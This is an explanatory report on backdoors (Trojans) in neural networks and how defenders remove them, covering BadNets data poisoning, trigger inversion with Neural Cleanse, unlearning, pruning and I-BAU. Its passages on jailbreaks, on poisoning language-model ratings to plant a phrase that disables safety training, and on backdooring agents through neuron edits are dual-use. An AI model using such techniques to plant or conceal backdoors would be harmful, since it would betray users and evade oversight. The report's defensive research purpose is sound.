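# Removing Trojans from neural networks by recovering the trigger and fine-tuning: costs, assumptions and limits

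## What is a Trojan, and what counts as removing one?

A Trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a neural network and that appears only when an input contains a particular trigger. The network works as expected on all other inputs, so ordinary testing does not expose the Trojan. To remove it, defenders usually start with trigger inversion, which uses optimisation to search for an input change that acts like the trigger. They then fine-tune the network (training it a little further) until that change no longer has its effect.

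An attacker can train a classifier that reads traffic signs from a car's camera so that a small yellow sticker on a sign makes it output "speed limit". The sticker is the trigger, and "speed limit" is the target label, the class that a Trojaned classifier outputs when the trigger is present. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019), which introduced trigger inversion, uses a strict definition of a Trojan, in which the odd behaviour occurs if and only if the trigger is present, and the same trigger sends inputs of any class to the same target label. Attackers can also build narrower Trojans, such as one that works only on stop signs.

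### How an attacker plants one

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built a sign reader of this kind. The US standards institute NIST (2025) counts their attack as the first to plant a Trojan by poisoning training data. They started with 8,612 images of US road signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. They copied some of the stop-sign images, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto the sign in each copy, and relabelled the copies "speed limit". Then they trained an ordinary network on the originals and the copies together. Training adjusts the weights to reduce error over the whole set, and only the yellow square separates an altered copy from a normal stop sign, so the network learns to detect the square as well as the signs. In one of their Trojaned networks, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that fired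 only when the trigger was in the image.

The attack success rate, the share of inputs carrying the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wanted, was 90.3%. Clean accuracy, the model's accuracy on inputs without triggers, was 89.3%. A network trained without the attack scored 90.0%, a difference no buyer would notice. As a trigger, a picture of a flower worked as well as the square. A picture of a bomb also worked, but it lowered clean accuracy by about three points. Gu and colleagues also stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified the photo as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

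A Trojan can reach a user through poisoned data from a third party, outsourced training, or a ready-made model that already contains it (Wang, Hassan and Akhtar, *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning*, 2022). According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), an attacker can also plant a Trojan in an AI agent without poisoned data or retraining, by editing fewer than ten rarely active neurons, though Microsoft has not seen attackers use this technique.

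### Adversarial examples and jailbreaks

Adversarial examples can look much like Trojan attacks from the outside. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a normally trained network gets it wrong. It exploits a weakness the network already had, whereas an attacker puts a Trojan into the weights before the user receives the model. Wang and colleagues' *Neural Cleanse* draws a different distinction, that an adversarial change works on only one image while a trigger works on any. This distinction is less reliable, because researchers have also found universal perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a network on many images.

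It is hard to tell from the finished model alone whether a weakness was planted or arose in ordinary training. This caused trouble in TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA. The programme started in 2020 to develop ways of detecting Trojans in finished models, and a 2022 extension added their removal. Research teams submitted software, which NIST ran on test models that the teams never saw. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) write in the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, that a strong misclassification in the presence of a patch could come from either a planted Trojan or a natural weakness. False alarms were a major problem throughout, and many came from models that were simply inaccurate on some class.

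A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to bypass its safety training. It requires no tampering with the model, and the same jailbreaks tend to work on different untampered models. A Trojan is specific to the model that the attacker altered. Reese and colleagues claim that no two Trojaned models share a trigger and behaviour. That is surely too strong, since an attacker could use the same sticker twice, but a defender cannot count on such reuse and so has to treat each model's trigger as unknown. They also claim that deliberate modification leaves clues in the weights, which gives the defender an advantage. The categories can overlap, since an attacker who poisons the human ratings used to train a language model can plant a trigger phrase whose only effect is to switch off the safety training.

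### What the defender has to work with

The defender has a trained model from someone else and can read and change its weights. *Neural Cleanse* also assumes that the defender has a set of correctly labelled samples and enough computing power to test and modify the network. The defender lacks the original training set, does not know the trigger or the target label, and often does not know whether the model contains a Trojan.

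The assumption most open to doubt is that labelled samples are available. In *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) call a trusted clean set held back from training a standard assumption of the field. They object that many methods also require clean data from the training set itself, which someone who downloads a public model is unlikely to have. It is more reasonable to expect fresh data of the same general kind, which for the sign reader would mean new, correctly labelled photographs of road signs without stickers.

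Testing on clean data alone will not reveal the Trojan. In the scenario Gu and colleagues describe, the user accepts a model if it reaches an agreed accuracy on a private validation set, and a Trojaned model passes. Retraining the model for a new task may not remove the Trojan either. Gu and colleagues took a Trojaned network that classified US traffic signs and retrained its final layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The new network's accuracy was 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% when the trigger, a yellow square, was present. When an honestly trained network was retrained in the same way, the square lowered its accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points.

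Discarding a suspect model is sometimes the right choice, but the user may have an uncommon task for which no other supplier exists, or may be tied to a particular base model. A user with validation data but no training data cannot retrain from scratch. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds computational demands and deployment constraints as reasons not to discard a model. The computational demands matter more as models grow, and TrojAI took up removal partly because it was often impractical to discard a valuable model after detecting a Trojan.

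The case against repair is that it may lower a model's accuracy without removing a Trojan. Reese and colleagues expect any mitigation to sacrifice some clean accuracy. A user whose model had no Trojan would lose that accuracy for no benefit. Even if there was a Trojan, the repair may only have made it fire less often.

### Correcting the weights, or guarding the inputs

Defences that try to stop a Trojan from acting fall into three families. Model correction changes the weights, or replaces the model with a new one derived from it. Sample rejection leaves the model unchanged and refuses inputs that seem to carry a trigger, based on the input itself or the activity it produces inside the network. Input purification also leaves the model unchanged, but alters each input to try to destroy any trigger before the model processes it. For the sign reader, rejection would mean declining to classify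 a sign with a suspicious patch, and purification might mean blurring every photograph slightly.

Purifying a photograph by blurring it also blurs the sign the model needs to recognise. Some recent methods use an image-generating model to restore what the cleaning step removed, but according to *SemPurify* (2026), the restoration can change fine visual detail.

Screening inputs can work well. One TrojAI team, from SRI, trained a separate network to judge inputs by the activity they caused in a sign classifier, using 300 reference images for comparison. On hidden test models, attacks still succeeded 20% of the time when suspicious inputs were rejected, and 7% of the time with a variant that corrected the internal activity. With simple weight pruning, attacks succeeded 24% of the time and accuracy fell far more. The team could train this network because it had 144 classifiers with known Trojans,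 which an ordinary defender does not have.

A guard leaves the Trojan in the weights, so it has to stay with the model and run on every input. Anyone who copies the weights without the guard also copies the Trojan. Correcting the weights produces an ordinary model that needs no guard. The rest of this report is about that kind of removal, and uses "repair" only for it.

### Scoring a repair

A good repair brings the attack success rate down and keeps clean accuracy up. Either is easy to achieve alone, since wiping the weights defeats any Trojan and leaving them untouched preserves all accuracy. TrojAI therefore combined the two in a score called fidelity:

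Fidelity = [(attack success before − attack success after) ÷ attack success before] × [clean accuracy after ÷ clean accuracy before]

The first factor is the relative drop in attack success, and the second is the share of normal performance that the model kept. Suppose repairing the sign reader lowers the attack success rate from 0.98 to 0.10 and clean accuracy from 0.95 to 0.90. The first factor is 0.88 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.898. The second is 0.90 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.947. Their product is about 0.85, which is respectable by the standards of the field, but the model still reads one stickered sign in ten as a speed limit.

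The first factor is relative, so it also doesn't show the model's initial attack success rate. It has the same value when the rate falls from 0.50 to 0.25 as when it falls from 0.95 to 0.475, although the second model still misclassifies nearly half of the stickered signs.

Clean models have no attack success to reduce, so TrojAI set the first factor to 1 for them, which makes their score the share of performance kept. Including clean models in the test set makes sense, because a defender who cannot tell them from Trojaned ones will "repair" both. Abad and colleagues found that most papers on defences do not discuss what happens to a clean model. A method that does nothing scores 0 on each Trojaned model, because attack success has not dropped, and 1 on each clean model. Its average score is therefore the share of clean models in the test set, or 0.5 if half are clean.

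This matters for TrojAI's own results. NIST's *mitigation-llm-instruct-oct2024*, which describes a round on language models, reports 21 hidden test models. The leaderboard snapshot in the final report gives each entry's average performance on Trojaned models, on clean models and on all models, and these averages are consistent with 12 Trojaned models and 9 clean ones. Doing nothing would then have scored 9 ÷ 21, or about 0.43. The best of the seven entries scored 0.52, and three scored below 0.43. One of those three had the lowest remaining attack success rate in the table, about 0.41. It had also reduced the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test used in place of clean accuracy for language models, to 0.25, the score expected from guessing among four answers.

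Clean accuracy can also hide damage to a single class, because it is an average over classes. In a test with 100 equally common classes, losing 25 points on one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.25 points, and gains on other classes can offset even that. Song and colleagues report a repair on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 classes, that cut the attack success rate to 0.05% and raised overall clean accuracy by 0.72 points, while the worst-hit class lost between 24 and 26 points. Few people would consider a traffic-sign classifier repaired if it lost that much accuracy on stop signs.

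Measuring the attack success rate requires the attacker's real trigger. NIST had the triggers because it planted the Trojans, but a defender in the field has only clean data and a suspicion, and so can't use this rate to check whether a Trojan has been removed. Reese and colleagues regard complete removal as an unsolved problem even when the triggers are available. A defender without the trigger must first find something that works like it.

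## How is an unknown trigger recovered?

A defender who has never seen the trigger can still search for it, because a computer can calculate how any small change to an image would affect the network's output. Most later searches are modeled on Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method by Wang and colleagues. For each label, Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest patch that makes the network give that label to nearly every image. If one label needs a much smaller patch than the others, it is probably the target label of a Trojan, and its patch is the recovered trigger.

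### Turning a trigger into numbers

Neural Cleanse represents a trigger with two grids of numbers. The pattern, Δ, holds a colour for every pixel. The mask, m, holds an opacity for every pixel, from 0 to 1. Stamping the trigger on an image x gives a new image x′:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

The multiplication is pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the image, and where the mask is 0, the image stays as it was. For a pixel with a brightness of 100, a pattern value of 250 and a mask value of 0.1 give a new brightness of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 250, or 115. For the yellow sticker on the traffic signs, the mask would be 1 on a small square and 0 everywhere else, and the pattern would be yellow inside the square.

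Although a real sticker is opaque, the mask can take values between 0 and 1 because this makes the search practical. An image of 32 × 32 pixels has 2^1024 possible masks made only of 0s and 1s, far too many to try. With a continuous mask, the computer can calculate whether raising each value slightly would help or hurt, then move every value a small step in the direction that helps. This is gradient descent, which is also used to train networks, but here the network's weights stay fixed and only the mask and the pattern change.

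### Balancing success against size

The search looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

over a set of clean images. In the first term, f is the network, y is the candidate label, and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the network gives y a high probability. The second term penalises large triggers. |m| is the L1 norm of the mask, which is the sum of all its values, so an opaque patch of 4 × 4 pixels has a norm of 16.

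The weight λ determines how much misclassification the search trades for a smaller trigger. Suppose one candidate trigger has a loss of 0.05 and a norm of 16, and another has a loss of 0.01 and a norm of 100. When λ is 0.01, their totals (loss plus λ times norm) are 0.21 and 1.01, so the search selects the smaller trigger. When λ is 0.0001, the totals are about 0.052 and 0.020, so it selects the larger one.

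No single λ suits every network and label, so the program changes it during the search. The published code for this step, *visualizer.py* (Wang, 2018), starts λ at 0, which lets the trigger grow to any size. Once the trigger has worked on at least 99% of the images for ten rounds in a row, the program sets λ to a preset value. After that, it multiplies λ by 1.5 after ten successful rounds in a row, to shrink the mask, and divides λ by about 1.8 after ten rounds in a row below 99%, to let the mask grow back. The program keeps the smallest mask that reached 99%, and it can stop early once λ has gone both up and down and the best mask has barely shrunk for twenty rounds.

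The search gives every clean image the candidate label, so the defender needs the images' correct labels only to fine-tune the network. Wang and colleagues ran their main experiments on the models' own training images, which a defender usually lacks. They repeated the detection test with half of the held-out test images and again separated every infected model from its clean counterpart.

### Why the target label stands out

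The search relies on a Trojan making one label easier to reach. A patch that makes a clean traffic-sign classifier label every sign a speed limit has to outweigh the shape, colour and lettering of all the other signs, but in the Trojaned classifier a small yellow square is enough. The defender looks for the smallest change that sends every image to a given label. For the target label, that change cannot be larger than the attacker's trigger, which already has this effect, but the trigger sets no such limit for the other labels.

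The ceiling helps only if the attacker chose a trigger much smaller than the changes required for clean labels. It also applies only to the smallest trigger that exists, and gradient descent can settle on a larger one.

The defender does not know the target label, so the program has to repeat the search for every label, and the computation grows with the number of labels. A defender who suspected one label would still have to search the others, because a mask's size means little without other masks to compare it with. The success rate of a recovered trigger does not help identify the target label, since the program adjusts λ until the trigger for each label works. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) tested Neural Cleanse on image classifiers adapted from CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text. The recovered triggers succeeded more than 99% of the time in both clean and infected models, so only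 the size of the mask could have distinguished the two.

For a clean label, the search usually finds something typical of that class. *Universal Soldier* (2023) shows this with a small network trained on handwritten digits, with the limit on mask size removed. The search recovered features of the trigger for the infected class and features unique to each class for the clean ones. On traffic signs or larger datasets, according to the paper, some natural features may be strong enough to yield a change about as small as a planted trigger.

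### The anomaly index

Wang and colleagues use the median absolute deviation to decide whether the smallest trigger is unusually small. They calculate how far each mask size is from the median size, take the median of those distances, and multiply it by 1.4826, which makes it equal to the standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution. A label's anomaly index is its mask size's distance from the median divided by this scaled deviation. A label counts as infected if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

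Suppose a classifier has ten labels, and the search returns masks with these sizes:

95, 102, 88, 110, 97, 105, 92, 99, 108, 16

The median is 98. The distances from it are 3, 4, 10, 12, 1, 7, 6, 1, 10 and 82, and their median is 6.5. Multiplying by 1.4826 gives about 9.6. The last label's mask size is 82 below the median, so its index is 82 ÷ 9.6, or about 8.5, far above the threshold. The next highest index is about 1.2, for the label with a mask size of 110, and that mask is larger than the median anyway.

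The mean and standard deviation would have given a much weaker signal. The single small value lowers the mean to 91.2 and raises the standard deviation to about 26, so the last label is only 2.9 standard deviations below the mean. One extreme value barely changes the median, which also remains reliable when a few labels are infected.

The index measures how unusual a label is within its own model. In this example, the other nine mask sizes are so close together that a mask of 78 would also have crossed the threshold, although it is only a fifth smaller than the median.

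### The original test

Wang and colleagues tested the method on six infected models. They built four with BadNets, which poisons the training data, and used as the trigger a white square in the bottom right corner that covered roughly 1% of the image. These models recognised handwritten digits (10 labels), German traffic signs (43), faces from the PubFig collection (65) and faces from YouTube videos (1,283). The other two models came from the earlier work that introduced Trojan Attack, and both recognised 2,622 faces. Trojan Attack does not require the original training set. The attacker picks some neurons in a trained network, designs a trigger that activates them strongly, and retrains the network to link them to the target label. One model's trigger was a square and the other's was a watermark of text and a symbol, and each covered 7% of the image.

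All six infected models had an anomaly index above 3, and all their clean counterparts were below 2. In every infected model, the true target label was among those that crossed the threshold. However, the two Trojan Attack models share one clean original, so the test included only five different clean models. A method that falsely flagged one clean model in three would still have about a 13% chance of flagging none of the five.

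Wang and colleagues are too confident when they equate an index above 3 with a probability of more than 99.7% that the model is infected. That figure is the chance that a single value drawn from a normal distribution falls within three standard deviations of the mean, but the test uses the smallest of many values. Among 1,283 normally distributed mask sizes, one or two would fall that far below the median by chance.

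The method was less precise about which labels were infected. In the YouTube model, it correctly flagged the target label, with an index of about 3.9, but it also flagged 23 clean labels. In the Trojan Attack model with the square trigger, it flagged one clean label. If mask sizes were normally distributed, about 29 of the YouTube model's 1,282 clean labels would cross the threshold of 2 by chance. However, the clean version of that model had no label above 2, so the normal distribution is a poor guide to these sizes, and chance may not fully explain the false flags.

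Wang and colleagues do not regard the false flags as a practical problem. They argue that users benefit from a warning because the marked labels are easier to reach than the rest, and they found that also repairing these labels reduced accuracy by less than 1%. That is reasonable for someone who has already decided to repair the model, but less helpful for someone deciding whether to accept a model or whether a supplier has tampered with it, since 23 of the 24 marked labels had nothing to do with the attack.

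Some false flags come from natural Trojans, trigger-like weaknesses that a model learned from ordinary data. A TrojAI team from Purdue and the University of Massachusetts developed a check called Ex-Ray to filter them out. As Reese and colleagues describe it, Ex-Ray first finds the neurons that separate two classes in clean images, meaning those whose values, when swapped between images of the two classes, also swap the labels. It then finds the neurons through which the recovered trigger works. If the two sets largely overlap, the trigger only imitates a real difference between the classes, and Ex-Ray treats it as natural. Adding Ex-Ray improved the overall accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%.

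With refinements of this kind, trigger inversion also worked on models its developers had never seen. In four TrojAI rounds on image classifiers, held in 2020 and 2021, the Purdue team's methods achieved an area under the ROC curve of between 0.90 and 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of Trojaned from clean models. These results are much stronger evidence than those from the original six models, but they apply to the improved methods, not to Neural Cleanse as first published.

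### How close the recovered trigger comes

A recovered trigger can work without being the one the attacker planted. All six recovered triggers in the original test succeeded more than 97.5% of the time, slightly more often than the planted ones, which is unsurprising because the search had optimised them for success. Comparing the recovered and planted triggers by size and by effect inside the network is a better way to check whether they match.

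Wang and colleagues identified the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that mattered most to each trigger, and measured how much the two sets overlapped. The last column shows the percentage of neurons common to both sets, calculated from their overlap ratios.

| Model | Attack | Planted mask size | Recovered mask size | Top neurons in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | BadNets | 16 | 12.0 | 89% |
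| Traffic signs | BadNets | 16 | 14.7 | 94% |
| YouTube faces | BadNets | 25 | 22.8 | 74% |
| PubFig faces | BadNets | 576 | 171.1 | 87% |
| Faces, square trigger | Trojan Attack | 3,481 | 311.2 | 19% |
| Faces, watermark trigger | Trojan Attack | 3,598 | 574.2 | 21% |

For the BadNets models, the recovered trigger appeared in the same corner as the planted square and looked roughly like it. Some pixels were missing and, in the colour models, many were not white. The match was weakest for PubFig, where the recovered mask was less than a third of the planted size. Wang and colleagues explain that the network may not have learned the square's exact shape and colour, and that the penalty on size removes any pixels the Trojan does not need.

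In the two Trojan Attack models, the recovered trigger was in a different part of the image and looked nothing like the planted one. It was also about 11 times smaller in one model and 6 times smaller in the other. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that retraining around a few chosen neurons also disturbs others, so a wide range of patterns can set off the Trojan, and the search returns the smallest.

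In these networks, the recovered trigger still activates neurons that the planted one uses, but only about half as strongly. In the model with the square trigger, the neurons most relevant to the Trojan had an average activation of 2.1 on clean images, 8.1 with the recovered trigger and 17.1 with the planted one. The watermark model showed a similar pattern. When Wang and colleagues ranked the neurons separately for each trigger, only about a fifth of the top neurons appeared in both rankings. In the BadNets models, the recovered trigger produced between 74% and 89% of the planted trigger's activation.

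### What a mismatch means for the repair

A repair that targets the neurons used by the recovered trigger can fail when that trigger differs from the planted one. In the Trojan Attack model with the square trigger, Wang and colleagues switched off the neurons that responded most to the recovered trigger. With 30% of the neurons in one layer switched off, the recovered trigger's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the planted trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender without the planted trigger could measure only the first rate and would have thought the repair had worked. Fine-tuning on the recovered trigger did far better on the same model, probably because training can adjust whichever weights need to change.

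Fine-tuning may weaken a Trojan even when the recovered trigger is only a rough match. According to *Isolate Trigger* (2025), if the defender knows the target label, unlearning (fine-tuning on images that carry a trigger but have correct labels) can bring the attack success rate below 30% even with randomly generated images as the triggers. Identifying the right label is therefore a large part of the task. But an attack that succeeds nearly 30% of the time is still dangerous. According to the same paper, repair is better when the recovered trigger is closer to the real one, and when an attack hides the trigger among an image's normal features, an imprecise search may recover those features instead.

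Removing the planted trigger's effect may not be enough to remove the Trojan either. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) found that many different patterns can activate the same Trojan, and that some often still work after the network has been fine-tuned to ignore the original trigger. They computed these patterns separately for each image, so an attacker could not simply print one on a sticker. Their result still weakens the assumption that a Trojan has only one trigger for the defender to find.

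### Later changes to the search

The most direct criticism of the Neural Cleanse search is that it optimises the mask and the pattern together, although the formula multiplies one by the other (Tao, Shen and colleagues, 2022, *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*). When the mask is close to 0, changing the pattern has almost no effect on the image, so the search gets little information about which colour to try. Raising the mask also does little to improve the result while the colour is wrong. The search can then get stuck at a local optimum, a solution that no small step improves although a much better one exists.

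The L1 norm adds to the problem because it measures total opacity, not the number of pixels. A mask with an opacity of 0.0156 on all 1,024 pixels of a small image has the same norm as an opaque 4 × 4 patch. Tao and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse tends to produce many such faint values. In one clean network, its trigger for turning planes into dogs altered 725 of the 1,024 pixels and worked on 66% of test images. The faint changes were necessary, since the success rate fell quickly once they had removed all but about 150 pixels. Their own method found a trigger of 39 pixels that worked on 83%.

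Instead of a mask, their method uses two variables for each pixel value, one that can only brighten it and one that can only darken it. Each variable passes through a tanh function, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends. One flat end stands for no change and the other for the largest possible change, so most pixels settle at one or the other. A single curve from full darkening to full brightening would not work as well, because it would put "no change" on its steep middle part, where values rarely settle. The size penalty sums the tanh outputs over all pixels, and the program adjusts the penalty's weight during the search much as Neural Cleanse adjusts λ.

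Tao and colleagues compared the methods on eight pairs of classes, using a clean network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Neural Cleanse's triggers altered at least 25,000 of about 50,000 pixels for each pair and worked on 42% of unseen images on average. The new triggers altered between 432 and 822 pixels and worked on 62%.

These are natural Trojans, so the comparison shows that the new search is better at finding small triggers, but not necessarily at exposing an attacker. A stronger search also finds smaller triggers for clean labels, and detection depends on the gap in size between those triggers and the target label's. The gain in detection was modest on ordinary patches. Tao and colleagues put their search into K-Arm, a scanner that saves time by choosing which label to work on next, and K-Arm's accuracy on 300 TrojAI models rose by 2%, from close to 90%.

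The gain was clearer on four published models whose trigger is a slight warping of the whole image. Neural Cleanse gave these models anomaly indices of 1.03 to 1.74, too low to detect any of them. The new search gave indices of 2.25 to 3.15 and detected all four. The networks had apparently learned to react to simple features that the warping creates, such as curly lines, which a small patch could imitate. In such cases, the recovered trigger reveals the Trojan but doesn't resemble the attacker's trigger.

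Other researchers have changed the search's criteria or its starting data. TopoTrigger, developed by the SRI team in TrojAI, favours triggers made of few connected pieces, like a real sticker. It also repeats the search, favouring triggers that differ from those already found, which raises the chance that one is close to the attacker's. *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* (Sun and Kolter, 2023) describes a method that needs only one clean image. It smooths the classifier by averaging its output over noisy copies of the input, then changes the image step by step towards the target class. On Trojaned ImageNet classifiers, the resulting patterns had success rates close to 100%, without an elaborate penalty on size or shape. According to Reese and colleagues, FeatureRE and UNICORN extend the search beyond patches to triggers such as a change in the style of the whole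 image.

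## How does fine-tuning teach a model to ignore the trigger?

Once the search has produced a trigger, the defender can stamp it on images and train the network on them with the correct labels, where the attacker used a false one. Wang and colleagues used this method, called unlearning, to repair the six Trojaned models on which they had tested their search.

They took 10% of the original training data, without any triggers, and stamped the recovered trigger on 20% of that sample. Then they trained the network for one epoch, a single pass through the sample. For the traffic-sign network, the sample was about 3,500 images, about 700 of them stamped. For the PubFig faces, they used the whole training set because it had only 5,850 images. The results generally did not depend much on the amount of data or the share of stamped images.

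### What the training changes

Unlearning minimises the loss

L(θ) = Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + Σ ℓ(y, f(x′))

where the first sum runs over the clean images and the second over the stamped ones. θ stands for the weights of the network f, and x′ is an image with the recovered trigger. The label y is now the image's correct label, whereas in the search it was the suspected target label. This time the trigger stays fixed and the weights change.

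The effect is easiest to see in the last layer, where every neuron has a weight towards every label. With cross-entropy loss, one training step on one image changes such a weight w by

change in w = −η · (p − t) · a

Here p is the probability the network assigns to the label, t is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others, a is the neuron's activation, and η is the learning rate, a small constant.

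Suppose the sign reader receives a stop sign with a yellow sticker and assigns a probability of 0.98 to "speed limit" and 0.01 to "stop". A neuron that detects the sticker has an activation of 10. If the image is labelled "stop", one step of gradient descent with learning rate η lowers the neuron's weight towards "speed limit" by 9.8η and raises its weight towards "stop" by 9.9η. On a stop sign without a sticker, the neuron's activation is close to 0, so these weights barely change. Training on stamped images therefore weakens the link between the sticker and the target label, and the clean images do little to restore it.

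Stamping images from many classes helps. If all the stamped images were stop signs, the network could learn that a sticker means "stop". With a mixture, training on a stamped warning sign pushes the weight from the sticker neuron to the "stop" output back down. The sticker then no longer helps predict any label, so the network has to rely on the rest of the sign.

Wang and colleagues' measurements fit this account. In their traffic-sign network, the neurons most relevant to the Trojan had an average activation of 43 on clean images, 270 with the recovered trigger and 304 with the planted one. For an error of a given size, an image stamped with the recovered trigger therefore changes these neurons' weights about six times as much as a clean image. The planted trigger works largely through the same neurons, so weakening their link to the target label weakens that trigger too.

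The correction shrinks as the network learns to classify the stamped images correctly, because p − t approaches 0. The network can learn this while still detecting the trigger, as long as the detection no longer changes its output, so traces of the Trojan can remain in the weights.

### Results on the six models

Wang and colleagues measured success with the attacker's planted trigger, which they had not used in the repair. They also tried two variations, one using the planted trigger instead of the recovered one and one using only clean images.

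| Model | Clean accuracy, before and after unlearning | Attack success before | After unlearning the recovered trigger | After unlearning the planted trigger | After training on clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.5% → 97.7% | 99.9% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 93.4% |
| Traffic signs | 96.5% → 92.9% | 97.4% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 95.7% |
| YouTube faces | 97.5% → 97.9% | 97.2% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 95.1% |
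| PubFig faces | 95.7% → 97.4% | 97.0% | 6.1% | 1.4% | 93.3% |
| Faces, square trigger (Trojan Attack) | 70.8% → 79.2% | 99.9% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 10.9% |
| Faces, watermark trigger (Trojan Attack) | 71.4% → 78.8% | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Unlearning the recovered trigger reduced the attack success rate from above 97% to 6.7% or less in every model. The largest loss of clean accuracy was 3.6 points, in the traffic-sign network. The stamped images were probably not the cause, since training on clean images alone lowered the same network's accuracy by 4.5 points. The two Trojan Attack models gained 7 to 8 points, and slightly more when trained on clean images alone. The attack had lowered their accuracy from 77.2% to about 71%, and any further training on correct labels seems to have undone that damage.

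Unlearning the planted trigger instead of the recovered one shows how much a perfect search would have helped. Wang and colleagues conclude that the recovered trigger is a good approximation of the planted one, which is true for the digits and traffic signs but less so for the faces. After unlearning the recovered trigger, the YouTube model still identified about one in fifteen stamped faces as the target person, while unlearning the planted trigger stopped the attack completely.

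Wang and colleagues made these repairs with the models' own training data. *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2021) later tested Neural Cleanse with 5,000 clean images kept out of training, on networks that classify CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. Neural Cleanse reduced the success of a white-square trigger from 98% to 9%, about the rate expected from random guessing, and clean accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. So the method doesn't need the original training data, at least for a simple trigger.

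### Why clean images cured only some of the models

Training on clean images alone hardly affected the four BadNets models, whose attack success rates stayed above 93%, but it lowered the rates of the two Trojan Attack models to 10.9% and 0%.

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how the attackers planted the Trojans, though they did not test this explanation. Trojan Attack retunes a few chosen neurons, so clean training that resets those neurons disables it. BadNets trains all the layers on poisoned data, which spreads the Trojan more widely and makes it harder to remove.

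The formula for the weight change suggests that the size of a model's errors also matters. The BadNets models already classified more than 95% of clean images correctly, so most of their errors on clean images were small and left little for training to correct. The Trojan Attack models misclassified more than a quarter of clean images, and their larger errors led to larger weight changes. Some of these changes may have disrupted the Trojan by accident.

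Most of the evidence for unlearning comes from the BadNets models. Their attacks still worked nearly every time after fine-tuning on clean images alone, but rarely worked when the fine-tuning included stamped images. Adding stamped images made no measurable difference in the watermark model and only lowered the attack success rate from 10.9% to 3.7% in the square model. Researchers have since developed stronger forms of clean fine-tuning, so the failure of a single epoch does not rule out the approach.

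### Switching neurons off instead

The recovered trigger can also guide pruning, which sets the output of selected neurons to 0. Wang and colleagues compared each neuron's activation on clean images and on images with the recovered trigger. They then pruned neurons in the second-to-last layer one at a time, starting with those whose activation differed most, until the recovered trigger stopped working.

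Wang and colleagues had to prune nearly 30% of the layer in the traffic-sign network to bring attack success close to 0, which lowered clean accuracy by about 5 points. They had to prune this much even though the top 1% of neurons were enough to make the Trojan work with all the others switched off. They explain that networks are highly redundant, so lower-ranked neurons can still carry the trigger's signal after the top ones are gone.

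The results of pruning depend heavily on which layer is pruned. The second-to-last layer of the YouTube model has only 160 neurons, and many of them are used for both the Trojan and normal recognition. Pruning that layer reduced attack success to 1.6% but lowered clean accuracy from 97.6% to 81.4%. By pruning at most 8% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, Wang and colleagues got attack success below 1% in all four BadNets models, and accuracy fell by less than 0.8 points. Pruning needs much less computation than unlearning, so a defender can try several layers to find a good one, using the recovered trigger to check each result.

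That check is reliable only if the recovered trigger closely matches the planted one. In the Trojan Attack model with the square trigger, where the match was poor, the planted trigger still worked 87.3% of the time after pruning. Unlearning reduced this to 3.7%, but most of its advantage over pruning came from further training of any kind, since training on clean images alone reduced the rate to 10.9%.

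### Searching and training in turn

Neural Cleanse finishes searching for a trigger before fine-tuning starts, but fine-tuning changes the network, and a different pattern may work on the repaired version. When Wang and colleagues planted nine triggers for the same label in a traffic-sign network, one round of search and repair removed only one. It took three rounds to reduce each trigger's success rate to below 5%.

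Zeng and colleagues turn this repetition into a single optimisation problem:

min over θ, max over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ C, of H(δ, θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(y, f(x + δ))

The pattern δ is added to each of the n clean images x, and C limits its size. In this minimax problem, the inner step (max) searches for the pattern that does most to make the network misclassify the images, and the outer step (min) changes the weights to reduce that pattern's effect. The inner step needs no target label, so one search replaces a separate search for each label. Adversarial training, a standard defence against adversarial examples, has the same form but computes a separate change for each image. Here all images share one pattern, as they would share a trigger.

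Zeng and colleagues tried the obvious solution, which alternates between finding the worst pattern for the current weights and training against it. In 20 runs with an existing algorithm for universal perturbations, the attack success rate fell slowly and erratically, and it varied widely between runs. One cause was that the algorithm adds together changes computed for individual images, which can cancel out. The other was that plain alternation treats the pattern as fixed while the weights change. This is harmless when the search has found the exact worst pattern, but it rarely does on a neural network.

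Their method, I-BAU, corrects for this by including the pattern's response in the gradient:

gradient = ∂H/∂θ + (dδ/dθ)ᵀ · ∂H/∂δ

The first term is the direct effect of the weights on the loss. The second is their indirect effect, since changing the weights would shift the pattern and that shift would affect the loss. At an exact maximum inside the size limit, ∂H/∂δ is 0, so the second term disappears.

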